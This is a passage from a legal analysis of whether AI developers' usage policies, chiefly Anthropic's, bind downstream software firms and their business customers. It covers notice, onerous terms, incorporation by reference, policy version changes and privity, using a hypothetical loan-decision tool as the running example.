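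The *Dahdah* court relied on two older California cases between businesses. In *Marin Storage & Trucking v. Benco Contracting* (2001), the terms on a crane company's form bound a contractor that had repeatedly signed it. In *Windsor Mills v. Collins & Aikman* (1972), a carpet maker was not bound by an arbitration clause in small print on the back of a yarn supplier's order acknowledgement, because a reasonable buyer would not have recognised it as part of an offer.

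The German Civil Code requires a company to point out its standard terms to consumers but relaxes that requirement when the customer is a business. In both kinds of contract, it excludes clauses so unusual that the customer could not have expected them.

### Whether a ban on misuse is onerous

Even if the software firm accepts that it agreed to the usage policy as a whole, it could argue in an English court that one rule was onerous and needed special notice. No developer seems to have tested this in court. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) found that developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction over these terms.

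Anthropic's ban on using Claude for fraud is an easy case for notice. It doesn't burden an honest business, and everyone would expect to find it in the policy. Customers already know not to commit fraud, so they could not reasonably complain that the developer should have highlighted the ban.

Anthropic's ban on using Claude to suggest whom the police should arrest is a harder case. In many places a company could lawfully sell software that does this, and the ban would end the business of a firm with no other product. The firm paid for a general-purpose model and may have spent a year building on it. It would argue that a term with that effect should not be one entry among dozens on a page it could reach only through another document. The firm could also lose its access and its indemnity for a breach, which looks like the combination of a small lapse and a huge liability that troubled Lord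 Justice Bingham.

Anthropic could reply that the rule imposes no charge or liability and only describes what it is selling. That resembles the reasoning in *Parker-Grennan*, where the rules set out what a player had to do to win and deprived nobody of a prize. It could also argue that a firm selling arrest software should expect AI developers to have views on the subject. This is the stronger reply, because "unusual" depends on what is normal in the trade. On Klyman's 2024 count, bans on disinformation were too common to be unusual, while restrictions on medical advice, which far fewer developers mentioned, would have been easier to call unusual.

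Bans on using a model's output to train competing models show why a term can be common and still harsh. Henderson and Lemley report that many companies have such a rule, so an AI start-up could hardly call it unusual, but it could call it onerous if training models was its whole business. (Their own doubts about these bans come mainly from copyright and competition law.)

Most restrictions on lawful uses probably become part of a business customer's contract through ordinary notice. The exception would be a rule that is rare among developers, prohibits the use the customer said it was buying the model for, and appears only deep in a linked page. If the developer's salesperson had spent a month helping to design the arrest software, a court might well ask why nobody mentioned the ban.

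The rule on loan denials falls well short of that. It allows the tool and requires someone to check its recommendations, which takes staff time but leaves the software firm with a product to sell. Credit is also an obvious area for such a rule, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have one. The firm would have a better complaint about the consequences if it lost the indemnity for every customer because of one clerk's three-second reviews. That complaint would support requiring special notice of the clause that removes the indemnity, but the duty to review would remain.

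### The software firm's click

The software firm clicked to accept the developer's terms before it got access, and those terms name the usage policy and link to it. That is almost certainly enough notice under English law. The notice came before the contract, the firm could take as long as it liked to read the terms, and a business buying a continuing service would expect standard terms. It makes no difference that the firm never opened the link. The answer should be the same under Irish law.

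In the United States the result depends more on how the page is designed. If the firm ticked an empty box next to "I agree to the Commercial Terms", the developer should win easily. If the page had only a "Continue" button and a grey line reading "I agree to the terms", the firm could cite *Chabolla* and *Godun*, although a judge might be less sympathetic to a company of software engineers than to the consumers in those cases.

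The developer would have to prove which page the firm saw, and sign-up pages change often. In both Ninth Circuit cases, the company relying on the agreement had the burden of proving it. The law firm Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) describes a case against Cleo AI, a financial app. The company's 2019 screen did not bind users because it did not tell them that pressing "Continue" meant accepting the terms, but two of the same people were bound by its 2025 screen, which had an "I agree" button. Proskauer advises companies to keep dated screenshots and logs of each click. A deployer that expects a dispute should take its own screenshots when it signs up.

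The software firm may also not want to win this argument. Ms Chabolla wanted to get rid of an arbitration clause and did not need the rest of ClassPass's terms. The software firm needs the developer's terms, because they give it the right to build a product on the model and commit the developer to covering intellectual property claims. If it persuades an American court that it never agreed to the terms, it loses both.

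## When the intermediary's contract refers to the developer's policy

The software firm's click did not commit the lender to anything, so the rule on loan denials can bind the lender only through the lender's own contract for the loan tool, which the software firm wrote. That contract probably mentions the developer's policy in a line or two rather than setting it out in full, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough to bind the lender.

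When a contract names another document and adopts it, courts read the two together. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. The parties can adopt a document that neither of them wrote, so a software firm and a lender can make Anthropic's usage policy part of their contract.

### What a reference needs

The reference must be clear and identify the document, and the other party must be able to get hold of it. *One Beacon Insurance Company v. Crowley Marine Services, Inc* (2011), decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, shows how this works when the document is on a website.

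Crowley, a barge owner, orally agreed on a repair job with Tubal-Cain, a ship repairer, and then mailed it a repair order that neither side signed. A notice in capitals on the first page stated that Crowley issued the order in accordance with the purchase terms on its website. Finding those terms from the home page took four steps, and they appeared in roughly four-point type. One of them required Tubal-Cain to cover Crowley's losses from injury claims, even if Crowley's own negligence had caused the injury. When a subcontractor's employee sued over an electric shock on the barge, Crowley demanded that Tubal-Cain cover its losses.

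Tubal-Cain's president had seen the notice but never looked at the website, because he thought the order only confirmed the oral deal. The court held the company to the terms anyway, because the notice was prominent and pointed to one website, where the terms had stayed in the same place. Tubal-Cain had also accepted the order without objection, as it had with eight earlier ones. The court applied maritime law but relied on general contract principles. California law also lets parties adopt another document's terms, as the Ninth Circuit noted in a 2015 banking case.

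Tubal-Cain had relied on a Fifth Circuit case, *Orduna v. Zen-Noh Grain* (1990), in which the reference failed. A shipowner's agent signed a form accepting "all applicable tariffs, rules, and regulations" of three organisations and certifying that the shipowner had received and read copies. After an accident with a grain elevator damaged the ship, the elevator's owner relied on a clause in one of its dock tariffs that protected it from its own negligence. The form did not identify that tariff by date or number, and the shipowner had never received it. Courts require unusually clear notice of such a clause, so a usage policy would face an easier test. But many software contracts use a similar phrase, such as "all applicable third-party terms", which also doesn't identify specific documents.

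Between businesses, a direct link can incorporate terms even when the contract doesn't expressly say so. In the Seventh Circuit's *Garage Door Systems, LLC v. Blue Giant Equipment Corp* (2025), a Canadian manufacturer's order form stated only where its "Terms and Conditions can be found", followed by a web address. The court held that this was enough to bind an American buyer to arbitrate in Ontario. It added that the words "subject to" or "incorporates by reference" would have removed all doubt, and that a link to a general home page would have been weaker. The case fell under an international treaty on the sale of goods, so it is only a rough guide to a software contract. The facts also differ, since a buyer who sees a link to the seller's own terms will assume that they govern the sale, whereas a lender has much less reason to assume that a link to another company's policy puts the lender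 under a duty.

The lender's contract may also adopt the usage policy indirectly, by adopting Anthropic's commercial terms, which in turn adopt the policy. An American court might accept this. According to JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Arbitration*, a UPS customer named Holl accepted three pages of service terms that did not mention arbitration. Those terms adopted another document, which he could find only through an index linked at the bottom of the UPS website. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Arbitration Provision* describes the path as "neither straight nor clear", but the arbitration clause in that document bound him. An English court might be less willing to accept indirect adoption, given the Court of Appeal's remark in *Parker-Grennan* about customers who have to follow too many links.

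### Harsh terms in the second document

English courts also accept terms on a website, but they are more suspicious of a harsh term there than of one on the page the customer signed. The leading example is *Blu-Sky Solutions v Be Caring* (2021), a dispute between two businesses.

Blu-Sky, a phone dealer, cold-called Be Caring, a social care provider, and offered to connect 800 staff phones to the EE network. Be Caring signed an order form stating that it had logged on to Blu-Sky's website and read the standard terms there, although it had done neither. When Be Caring cancelled soon afterwards, Blu-Sky claimed £180,000 under clause 4.6 of those terms, which set an "administration charge" of £225 for each cancelled connection.

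The High Court judge held that the standard terms as a whole were part of the contract, but that clause 4.6 was not. HSF Kramer's *A party could not rely on a contractual term* (2021), a law firm's note on the case, reports his two reasons for including the terms. A customer could reach them through a link on the website, and it was reasonably clear that the mobile phone terms applied rather than the separate landline terms. The judge described clause 4.6 as "cunningly concealed in the middle of a dense thicket". Birketts' *Am I bound by the small print in a contract*, another firm's note, records that the charge was almost eight times the profit Blu-Sky lost on each handset.

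Blu-Sky had argued that a signature binds a party to onerous terms in all but extreme cases. The judge confined that principle to terms in the signed document itself. When the signed document only refers to the term, the ordinary rule applies, and the party relying on an onerous term must have fairly drawn attention to it. Clause 4.6 would probably have become part of the contract if Blu-Sky had printed it on the order form. (Blu-Sky would still have lost, because the judge also held that the charge was an unenforceable penalty.)

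The usage policy is nearly always in a separate document from the software firm's order form, so the lender's signature on the form does not settle whether every rule in the policy applies. This matters little for the duty to review loan decisions, which is an ordinary term. The software firm would have more trouble if it charged a fixed sum for each breach of that duty. At Blu-Sky's rate of £225, the clerk's 200 quick denials in one morning would cost the lender £45,000. A clause like that would need a prominent warning on the order form. The software firm could not rely on its competitors having similar clauses, because the judge gave that argument little weight when Blu-Sky made it.

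Be Caring also thought the form was a step towards a contract with EE and did not realise that it was making a separate one with the dealer, Blu-Sky. The judge held that it had still contracted with Blu-Sky, although the confusing form counted against Blu-Sky on clause 4.6. A lender could easily make the same mistake with a software firm whose order form prominently displays the developer's brand.

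### Why general words bring in so little

Blu-Sky's form referred to Blu-Sky's own terms. A software firm that refers to the developer's terms is bringing in terms from a contract with someone else, and courts have long been wary of broad wording that does this.

The main English authority comes from shipping. A charterparty is a contract to hire a ship. A bill of lading is a receipt for cargo that also contains the terms of carriage, and it can pass from one cargo owner to the next. In *T W Thomas and Co Ltd v Portsea Steamship Co Ltd* (1911), a bill of lading adopted "all other terms and conditions and exceptions" of the charterparty, which contained an arbitration clause. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that these words did not bring in the arbitration clause because only clear and explicit language could do so.

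In *Stellar Shipping v Hudson Shipping Lines* (2010), the High Court quoted several reasons judges have given for this rule. General words bring in only the terms that bear directly on the subject of the new contract, such as carriage and unloading in the case of a bill of lading. An arbitration clause is a personal arrangement between the companies that made it, and it takes away the right to go to court. Its wording may not fit a dispute between anyone else. Someone who acquires a bill of lading may never have seen the charterparty.

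Much of this reasoning doesn't help a lender that wants to escape a usage policy. A rule about how people may use the model bears directly on a contract for a tool built on that model. Anthropic's policy already covers the end users of products that integrate Claude, so its wording doesn't need to be adjusted to fit the lender, and anyone can read it online. The reasoning applies better to the rest of the developer's contract. Anthropic's customers in the United States agree to arbitrate in San Francisco, and Anthropic's limit on liability depends on the fees the customer paid in the previous year, but the lender has paid Anthropic nothing. A general reference to "the provider's terms" would probably not incorporate such clauses, even if it incorporated the usage policy.

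The lender would have a stronger argument if the software firm had negotiated its own version of the policy. The lender could not have seen that version, so it would be in much the same position as the holder of the bill of lading.

The strict English rule may not extend to usage policies. In the cases listed in Casemine's *Habas Sinai VE Tibbi Gazlar Isthisal Endustri AS v. Sometal SAL*, courts have applied it only to arbitration or jurisdiction clauses. In one construction case on that list, *Aughton v Kent* (1991), two judges disagreed about whether general words could carry an arbitration clause down a chain of subcontracts. In *Stellar*, Mr Justice Hamblen expressed doubts about extending the rule to new situations. A lender should therefore rely mainly on the ordinary argument that the software firm's wording was unclear.

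Courts are more relaxed when a contract refers to earlier contracts between the same parties. In *Habas* (2010), a Turkish company bought steel scrap from a Lebanese one, and their latest contract ended "all the rest will be same as our previous contracts". Only some of the fourteen previous contracts contained a clause for arbitration in London. The judge held that the phrase incorporated the London clause, because both sides had already agreed to it and a businessperson would read "all the rest" literally.

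*Habas* matters when a software contract is renewed. If the lender's first contract properly adopted the usage policy, a renewal email reading "same terms as last year" would probably carry it forward. The email would not do so if the policy had appeared only in the software firm's contract with the developer.

American courts often interpret a broad reference to another document by asking what the reference was for. In *Guerini Stone Co. v. P. J. Carlin Construction Co.* (1916), a subcontractor agreed to do the concrete and stone work on a post office and court building "agreeable to the drawings and specifications". The main contract between the builder and the government allowed the government to cause delays, and the builder argued that the subcontractor had to accept those delays too. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because the subcontract referred to the outside documents only to show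 what work to do, and a reference made for one purpose adopts a document for that purpose alone.

A software contract can easily contain a limited reference like this. Suppose the lender's contract includes the sentence "the model provider's terms determine who owns the outputs". The software firm could not use it to enforce the rule on reviewing loans, even if the sentence named Anthropic's terms precisely and linked to them.

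### "Subject to the model provider's terms"

Suppose the lender's contract mentions the developer only once: "The AI features are subject to the model provider's terms." The lender has three good objections.

The sentence does not name the provider. The tool may use two developers' models, or the software firm may have switched developers without telling the lender.

The clause does not identify the terms either. Anthropic alone has commercial terms, a usage policy, a policy on supported countries and a set of terms for specific services. If the software firm buys Claude through Amazon, there are Amazon's terms as well. In *Blu-Sky*, the customer could at least tell which of two sets of terms applied.

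It is also unclear whether the lender is promising anything. "Subject to" could mean either that the lender must obey the provider's rules or that the software firm supplies the AI features only as far as the provider allows, so the lender cannot complain if the provider changes or withdraws the model. The second reading is quite plausible because the sentence is about the features, not the lender's conduct. The Seventh Circuit treated "subject to" as clear wording, but it was discussing a seller's reference to its own terms of sale.

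A court would probably find that this sentence alone does not require the lender to review its loan denials. The software firm could still win if other parts of the contract supplied the missing details. For instance, the order form might name Claude as the only model and link to the usage policy, and the firm's user guide might explain the review rule. A court would then have much less reason to doubt what the parties meant.

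### What real clauses make the deployer promise

A pass-through clause requires a party to impose the same restriction on its own customers. Developers and software firms use several versions of wording that resembles a pass-through clause, but few of these versions make the deployer promise anything.

The weakest is the duty in Anthropic's 2024 Vertex AI terms to make "reasonable efforts" to keep one's customers within the usage policy. If the software firm had bought Claude on these terms, it would have owed Anthropic only those efforts, and the lender would have made no promise to Anthropic. The firm could meet its duty by putting the review rule in the lender's contract, explaining it and perhaps checking occasionally that the lender followed it. If the clerk then ignored the rule, the firm would not be in breach.

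Anthropic's present commercial terms are stricter. Under them, "Customer and its Users may only use the Services" in line with the usage policy, with no exception for a customer that tried to prevent violations. One clerk's misuse could therefore cause problems for the software firm even if the firm did everything right. Anthropic can suspend the firm's access if it reasonably believes that any User is breaking the policy. The firm must also defend Anthropic against outside claims related to such use, so it could have to pay if a rejected borrower sued Anthropic.

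The words "its Users may only" in the commercial terms do not bind the lender, which is not a party to those terms, or require the software firm to put the policy in the lender's contract. The only thing the terms expressly require the firm to tell its Users is that the model's factual statements may be wrong and need checking. The firm has a strong reason to get a promise from the lender, because otherwise it carries the whole risk of the lender's conduct, but Anthropic leaves that to the firm.

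Anthropic goes a little further for Claude for Work, its plans for teams and large organisations. The customer must inform its Users that their use is subject to Anthropic's policies, including the usage policy. If the lender bought such a plan for its staff, the lender would be the customer and the clerk a User. The lender would owe Anthropic a duty to follow the policy. The clerk would only have been told about the policy, which is not the same as promising to follow it, although the lender could still discipline the clerk as an employee.

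Some software firms do require their customers to accept the developer's terms. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software-as-a-service agreements, under which the customer agrees "to be bound by the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. The clause names the document, gives its address and incorporates it by reference. A lender that accepted the clause would be making that promise to the software firm. Whether Anthropic could also enforce it depends on the law on third-party rights under contracts.

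Adopting the whole document also causes problems, because Anthropic wrote its commercial terms for companies that buy from Anthropic. If the lender becomes the "Customer", the terms appear to let it build products on Claude and require it to pay Anthropic's prices. If the software firm is still the "Customer", the lender is one of its Users. The label makes no difference under the usage policy, because the same sentence covers Customers and Users. A court would probably hold the lender to the policy and disregard the clauses that make no sense between a lender and its software supplier. The reference to the "most current version" raises the separate question of whether parties can agree in advance to rules that someone else may change.

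### A clause that would work

A software firm can avoid most of these arguments by adding a few sentences to its contract. The clause below is for a loan tool that runs on Claude, and each part addresses a specific weakness.

| Wording | Weakness it cures |
|---|---|
| "The Loan Tool uses Claude, a model developed by Anthropic." | "The model provider" does not tell the lender whose policy applies. |
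| "Anthropic's Usage Policy effective 12 November 2026, attached as Schedule 1, is part of this agreement." | The form in *Orduna* did not identify the tariff, and the shipowner never received it. |
| "Customer must comply with the Usage Policy when using the Loan Tool and when acting on its recommendations." | "Subject to" may not amount to a promise, and a reference to the software alone might not cover what the clerk does afterwards. |
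| "In particular, a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before Customer approves or refuses a loan, and Customer must tell the applicant that AI produced it." | The lender could otherwise complain, as Be Caring did, that the term it broke was buried in a second document. |
| "Customer owes these duties to Supplier. Anthropic's other terms do not apply to Customer." | Adopting the commercial terms wholesale would leave it unclear which of them applied and who could rely on them. |
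| "Supplier may suspend access if Customer breaches this clause or Anthropic suspends Supplier." | The software firm could lose the model and still owe the lender a working tool. |

The fourth part belongs on the order form, where the lender's managers will see it. However, a summary can be stricter than the original. This one, for example, omits Anthropic's exemption for fixed formulas. The software firm can solve this by adding that the Usage Policy prevails if the two differ.

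Attaching the policy prevents later disputes about what the lender agreed to. But the attached text will go out of date when Anthropic revises the policy, while the software firm may have to follow the new version.

### Three versions of the lender's contract

In the first version, the contract describes the loan tool, the price and the support hours, but does not mention a developer or a usage policy. So the clerk's three-second reviews don't break any promise by the lender about the policy. The software firm might argue that the parties must have intended the lender to follow the policy, but English and American courts are reluctant to add terms that the parties could easily have written. The firm is still answerable to the developer for what the lender does, and has no matching claim against the lender. Its best argument would be that an earlier contract with the lender included the policy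 and was renewed on the same terms.

The second version contains the sentence about "the model provider's terms". The lender would probably win here too, but it would have to argue the point. Much would depend on details the lender may not control, such as whether the order form named Claude or whether the software firm's emails linked to the policy. A lender that wants certainty should ask which document the sentence means before it signs. The software firm should want to answer, since it would have to prove that the reference was clear.

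The third version contains the clause in the table, so the lender has agreed to have a qualified person meaningfully review each recommendation. It can't avoid that duty by showing that nobody opened Schedule 1. The remaining question is whether a three-second review can be meaningful. If it can't, the software firm can suspend the lender or sue it for breach. The developer is not a party to this contract, and the lender's promise does not by itself allow the developer to sue the lender.

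## Which version of a changing policy applies

A software firm may attach Anthropic's usage policy to a customer's contract, but Anthropic revises that policy often. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions since September 2023. Anthropic announced the newest on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. Conduct that complies with one version can break another, and two contracts in the same chain may adopt different versions.

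### What changed in November 2026

Anthropic described most of the changes as clarifications, but some changed whether particular deployers were complying. Until 11 November, the policy banned "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". A consultancy that used Claude to write each voter a different leaflet, based on what it knew about them, broke this rule even if every leaflet was accurate. Rijo reports that Anthropic has removed the rule. The consultancy can now send the leaflets, as long as it obtained the data lawfully and doesn't mislead voters or hide who is paying.

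But the change tightened the rules for a warehouse that lets Claude steer a lifting machine with nobody watching. Anthropic's policy now requires a qualified person who can see the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude, and something other than the model must enforce limits on the machine's speed and force. Anthropic presented these controls as an addition, so a warehouse without them could have complied on 11 November and been in breach the next day without changing anything.

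The loan tool is a less obvious case. When Anthropic announced the previous version in August 2025, it said the high-risk requirements applied when a model's outputs were consumer-facing, "and not for business to business interactions". The tool shows its recommendations only to the lender's clerk, so the software firm could reasonably have told the lender that that version did not require anyone to review them. The current version has no exception for business customers, and its rule on loan denials therefore applies to the tool.

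Anthropic might answer that the old version also covered the lender, since a loan denial ultimately reaches a consumer. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade article, reports Anthropic's position that the duties have not changed and that the policy now specifies when they apply. But Anthropic's 2025 announcement supports the lender. The lender has a respectable argument that denials before 12 November required no review, but it loses that argument for any later denial that the new version governs.

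### Thirty days' notice in the standard contract

Anthropic reserves the right to update its commercial terms at any time. An update takes effect 30 days after Anthropic posts it or the customer otherwise receives notice, except that changes made in response to new law apply immediately. No change applies retroactively. Any other amendment needs both parties' signatures, so a salesperson's emailed promise to keep the old terms may have little legal effect.

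This clause refers to "these Terms" and doesn't mention the usage policy. The Anthropic terms of May 2024 adopted a policy "which may be updated by Anthropic", but the current terms have dropped those words. A customer who argued that it agreed only to the policy in force when it signed up would probably fail, because another clause in the current terms defines "these Terms" as including the usage policy.

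Anthropic can also use the amendment clause to tighten the rest of the contract. A software firm that signed up in May 2024, when Anthropic asked only for "reasonable efforts" to control its customers, is now bound by the stricter current wording if it still uses the service and Anthropic's updates were valid.

Anthropic gave 35 days' notice of the November policy, so it could have chosen a date as early as 7 November. During those five weeks, the link in the commercial terms led to a text that was not yet in force. On 9 October, the policy page already showed the new version under the heading "Effective November 12, 2026", with a link to the previous one. An engineer who checked the page on 20 October and missed the date would have read the wrong rules for that day's work. A firm that first signed up on 20 October accepted terms that already linked to the November text, so Anthropic would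 hardly need the amendment clause to hold that firm to the new rules from 12 November.

### The version sold to federal agencies

Anthropic offers American federal agencies a more stable arrangement when they buy through the reseller Carahsoft. The usage policy in effect on the order's start date is attached to the order. Anthropic can announce an update by email, but it doesn't apply during the current order term unless the agency buys more services in that term. Changes required by new law still apply immediately.

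Suppose an agency placed a one-year order starting on 1 March 2026. The September 2025 policy would govern its use until the end of February 2027, more than three months after the new version began to bind ordinary customers. If the agency bought extra capacity in January 2027, the update would take effect then, apparently for all its use and not just the extra capacity. To keep the old rules for the full year, the agency would have to wait until its next order to buy more capacity.

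An agency that considers an update a "material change" under federal purchasing rules can also ask to negotiate. The value of that right is unclear, because the agency agrees elsewhere in the same contract that such updates are non-material.

A contract that fixes the policy version can still attach the wrong one. The service terms and privacy policy in the Carahsoft package date from May 2025, but the usage policy dates from 6 June 2024. Anthropic marks that text as replaced, and Rijo lists a successor that took effect on 26 June 2024. If an agency ordered under these documents in the summer of 2025, its contract would call for the policy then in effect but attach an older one. The agency could fairly insist on the text it had received.

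### Whether one party can change the rules alone

The basic American rule is that a party "can't unilaterally change the terms of a contract". The Ninth Circuit said this in *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), as quoted by the legal news service Out-Law. A telephone company had posted a revised contract on its website, with new charges and an arbitration clause, without telling its customer, Mr Douglas. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2007), he went four years without visiting the site. The court held that the revised contract was only an offer, and that he could not have accepted an offer he didn't know about. As Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2007) summarised the ruling, customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes, because they would otherwise have to compare every word of the posted contract with the one they had.

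Unlike Mr Douglas, Anthropic's customers agreed in advance that Anthropic could make changes. (Davis Wright Tremaine assumed that he had not agreed to amendment by posting.) Still, a developer that relied on posting alone would invite the same argument. Anthropic promises to email customers when it updates the usage policy, but the email needs to reach someone. In *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), Amazon relied on updated terms that it said it had emailed to its delivery drivers. The Ninth Circuit held that Amazon had not proved adequate notice, so the older terms governed the dispute. The same could happen to a developer whose only contact at a customer is an engineer who has left. A fresh click, as in the Cleo AI case, would be better evidence than an email.

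A contractual power to change terms also has limits. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal judge in Texas refused to enforce the arbitration clause in the video rental chain's online terms, which Blockbuster could change at any time, with or without notice. Because Blockbuster could change the clause even after a dispute had arisen, its promise to arbitrate was illusory, meaning that it committed Blockbuster to nothing.

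Anthropic's clause avoids the worst problems of a changing policy because it rules out retroactive changes and usually gives customers 30 days' notice. A customer that dislikes an update can end the contract in that time. Anthropic can also end the contract without a reason on 30 days' notice, so being able to change the policy on similar notice gives it little extra leverage.

California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with American customers, also limits the subjects a change can cover. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), a bank had the power to change "any term" of its customers' accounts and used it to add an arbitration clause, which it sent out with their bills. The California Court of Appeal held that this power did not extend to a kind of term that the original contract had not addressed. A new restriction on using Claude would normally pass this test, since the customer's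 original contract already restricted use, but a new fee for each breach, added to the usage policy, might not.

English courts are more willing to enforce a clear variation clause. In *Lombard Tricity Finance v Paton* (1989), the Court of Appeal allowed a lender to raise a borrower's interest rate unilaterally because the credit agreement let it do so on notice. Under *Wandsworth London Borough Council v D'Silva* (1998), an employment case, one party needs clear wording to be able to change the other's obligations. In *Paragon Finance v Nash* (2001), the Court of Appeal held that a lender must not use a power over interest rates dishonestly, arbitrarily or for an improper purpose.

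A ban that a developer adds after finding misuse should easily satisfy *Paragon*. Anthropic attributes some of its November changes to misuse it had observed in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. A ban added to seriously damage one customer that had become a competitor would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

These English cases matter most for the software firm's own contracts, because Anthropic's British customers contract under Irish law. A firm selling to German customers has to be more careful, because in 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a bank's standard clause that treated a consumer's silence as consent to almost any change in the bank's terms. Business customers get less protection, but a German software firm cannot safely assume that "Customer accepts each new policy unless it objects" would be enforceable.

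### How the lender and the software firm end up on different versions

Anthropic's update changes its contract with the software firm, but it doesn't affect the lender's contract unless that contract provides for it. If the lender's contract attaches a dated policy, that version applies until the firm and the lender replace it. If the contract merely names "Anthropic's Usage Policy", a court would probably apply the version that existed when they signed, because that is the one they could have read. Only wording such as "the most current version" clearly binds the lender to later changes.

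Suppose the software firm accepts Anthropic's terms on 2 March 2026 and sells the loan tool to the lender on 1 June. Suppose also that every notice arrives and that Anthropic issues no further update before June 2027. The table compares a contract that attaches the policy with one that adopts the most current version.

| Date | Software firm's duty to Anthropic | Lender's duty, policy attached | Lender's duty, "most current version" |
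|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2026: software firm signs up | September 2025 text | None yet | None yet |
| 1 June 2026: lender signs | September 2025 text | September 2025 text | September 2025 text |
| 8 October 2026: Anthropic posts the new policy | September 2025 text | September 2025 text | September 2025 text |
| 12 November 2026: new policy takes effect | November 2026 text | September 2025 text | November 2026 text |
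| 1 June 2027: lender renews on "the same terms" | November 2026 text | September 2025 text | November 2026 text |

If the clerk approved the 200 denials on 3 November, the old text would govern both contracts, and both companies could argue that it did not require a review. Anthropic could not rely on the new wording even if it investigated in December, because its changes are not retroactive.

If the clerk approved them on 16 November, the software firm would be answerable to Anthropic under the new policy. A lender whose contract attached the old policy could still argue that it had broken no promise, because the requirements it had accepted did not cover business-to-business outputs. The software firm could then lose access to Claude over conduct that its contract with the lender allowed. A lender whose contract adopted the "most current version" would not have this defence, although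 it could complain if the software firm had known about the change for five weeks without telling it.

The answer is less clear if the tool recommends a denial on 11 November and the clerk approves it on the 12th. The new text requires a review before someone uses the recommendation to implement a decision, so the date of the approval should count. Applying the rule to a decision that nobody has made yet is not retroactive.

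A lag can also leave a deployer under stricter rules than the developer wants. If the campaign consultancy bought its leaflet software in June 2026 under a contract with the old policy attached, it must still keep its promise to the supplier not to target individual voters. Anthropic no longer objects, but only the supplier can release the consultancy from that promise. Most suppliers would agree if asked, since they have no reason of their own to keep the ban.

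The software firm can close the gap by attaching the policy and reserving a right to replace it by email whenever Anthropic issues a new one. The firm normally gets at least 30 days' notice from Anthropic, so if it promises the lender 30 days, it has to forward the update the same day. If it promises 14 days, it has about two weeks to read the new policy and work out what the lender must do differently. The lender should ask for a right to cancel if a change makes the tool useless to it. The contract also needs a separate sentence allowing immediate replacement when the law requires a change, because the firm may learn of such a change on the day it takes effect.

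## Reaching a deployer who never agreed to the policy

Suppose the lender signed the first version of its contract, which does not mention a developer or a usage policy. Anthropic learns about the clerk's 200 denials and wants to act against the lender, perhaps because it is larger than the software firm.

The lender has not promised anyone that it will review loan denials. To hold the lender liable, Anthropic therefore needs either an exception to privity (the rule that a contract binds only its parties) or a tort claim, which does not require a contract between them. The exceptions to privity all require something missing here, usually the lender's consent. A claim for inducing breach of contract is more promising, but the lender would probably have to do more than ignore the policy.

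### Suing on a promise made to someone else

Under the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*, an outsider can enforce a term of an English contract if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term "purports to confer a benefit" on the outsider, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend the outsider to be able to enforce it. Either way, the contract must expressly identify the outsider by name, as a member of a class or by description.

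Some software firms' contracts would pass this test. The clause that Law Insider reproduces names Anthropic, and a customer's promise to be bound by a company's terms looks like a promise for that company's benefit. In an English contract, Anthropic could probably use this clause to enforce the usage policy against the customer, unless the contract also had the common boilerplate stating that only the parties may enforce it. A clause under which the lender owes its duties "to Supplier" would probably also prevent Anthropic from enforcing the policy.

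California's test is harder for the developer to meet. In *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC* (2019), an employee who said she had been underpaid sued ADP, her employer's payroll firm, for breaching its contract with the employer. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim. An outsider must show that it would benefit from the contract, that benefiting it was a "motivating purpose" of the parties, and that letting it sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. The parties' knowledge that the outsider would benefit is not enough. The employer had hired ADP for its own benefit, and lawsuits from employees would have raised ADP's prices.

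A software firm that makes its customers follow Anthropic's policy is also mostly helping itself, since it could lose access to Claude if they don't. Anthropic could reply that a promise to be bound by its terms has little point if Anthropic cannot rely on those terms. That argument might succeed with the Law Insider clause, but it would be much weaker with a clause that only required the customer to follow the usage policy and let the software firm suspend access. In an earlier case about job training, the same court treated a contract's procedure for handling breaches as a sign that outsiders could not sue.

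Neither rule helps Anthropic against this lender, because both determine who may sue on a promise and the lender has made no promise about reviews. Its contract might include a general promise not to misuse the tool, but that wording wouldn't identify Anthropic or mention its policy. Privity also prevents Anthropic and the software firm from using their own contract to impose a duty on the lender. German law likewise lets two parties give an outsider a right but not a duty.

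### The software firm as Anthropic's agent

An agent can make a contract for someone else, and shipping lawyers have used this to get around privity. In *The Eurymedon* (1974), a carrier's bill of lading limited claims over the cargo, and the carrier stated that it was also contracting as agent for the firms it hired. One of them, a stevedoring company, damaged the cargo while unloading it. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard final appeals from New Zealand, held that the cargo owner's promise to limit its claims became a contract with the stevedore once the stevedore did the work.

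To use this reasoning, Anthropic would have to prove that it had authorised the software firm to make contracts for it and that the firm was doing so when it sold the loan tool. A firm that buys access to a model and sells its own product is normally acting for itself. The argument could still succeed if the lender did not know the firm was acting for Anthropic, because English and American law both allow an agent to contract for a principal it never mentions. But Anthropic would then acquire only the contract that the software firm had made, which contains no usage policy.

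Agency is more likely to matter when someone acts for the lender. Suppose a consultant installs the tool and opens an Anthropic account in the lender's name. If the lender told the consultant to get the tool working and left the details to the consultant, the consultant probably had authority to accept ordinary sign-up terms. The lender would then have its own contract with Anthropic, even if none of its employees had seen the sign-up page.

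### Terms that bind the owner of goods

In one unusual situation, English law holds people to terms that someone else agreed. It involves bailment, which means possessing another person's goods, as a dry cleaner or a warehouse does. A bailee may pass the goods to another company, the sub-bailee, on that company's terms.

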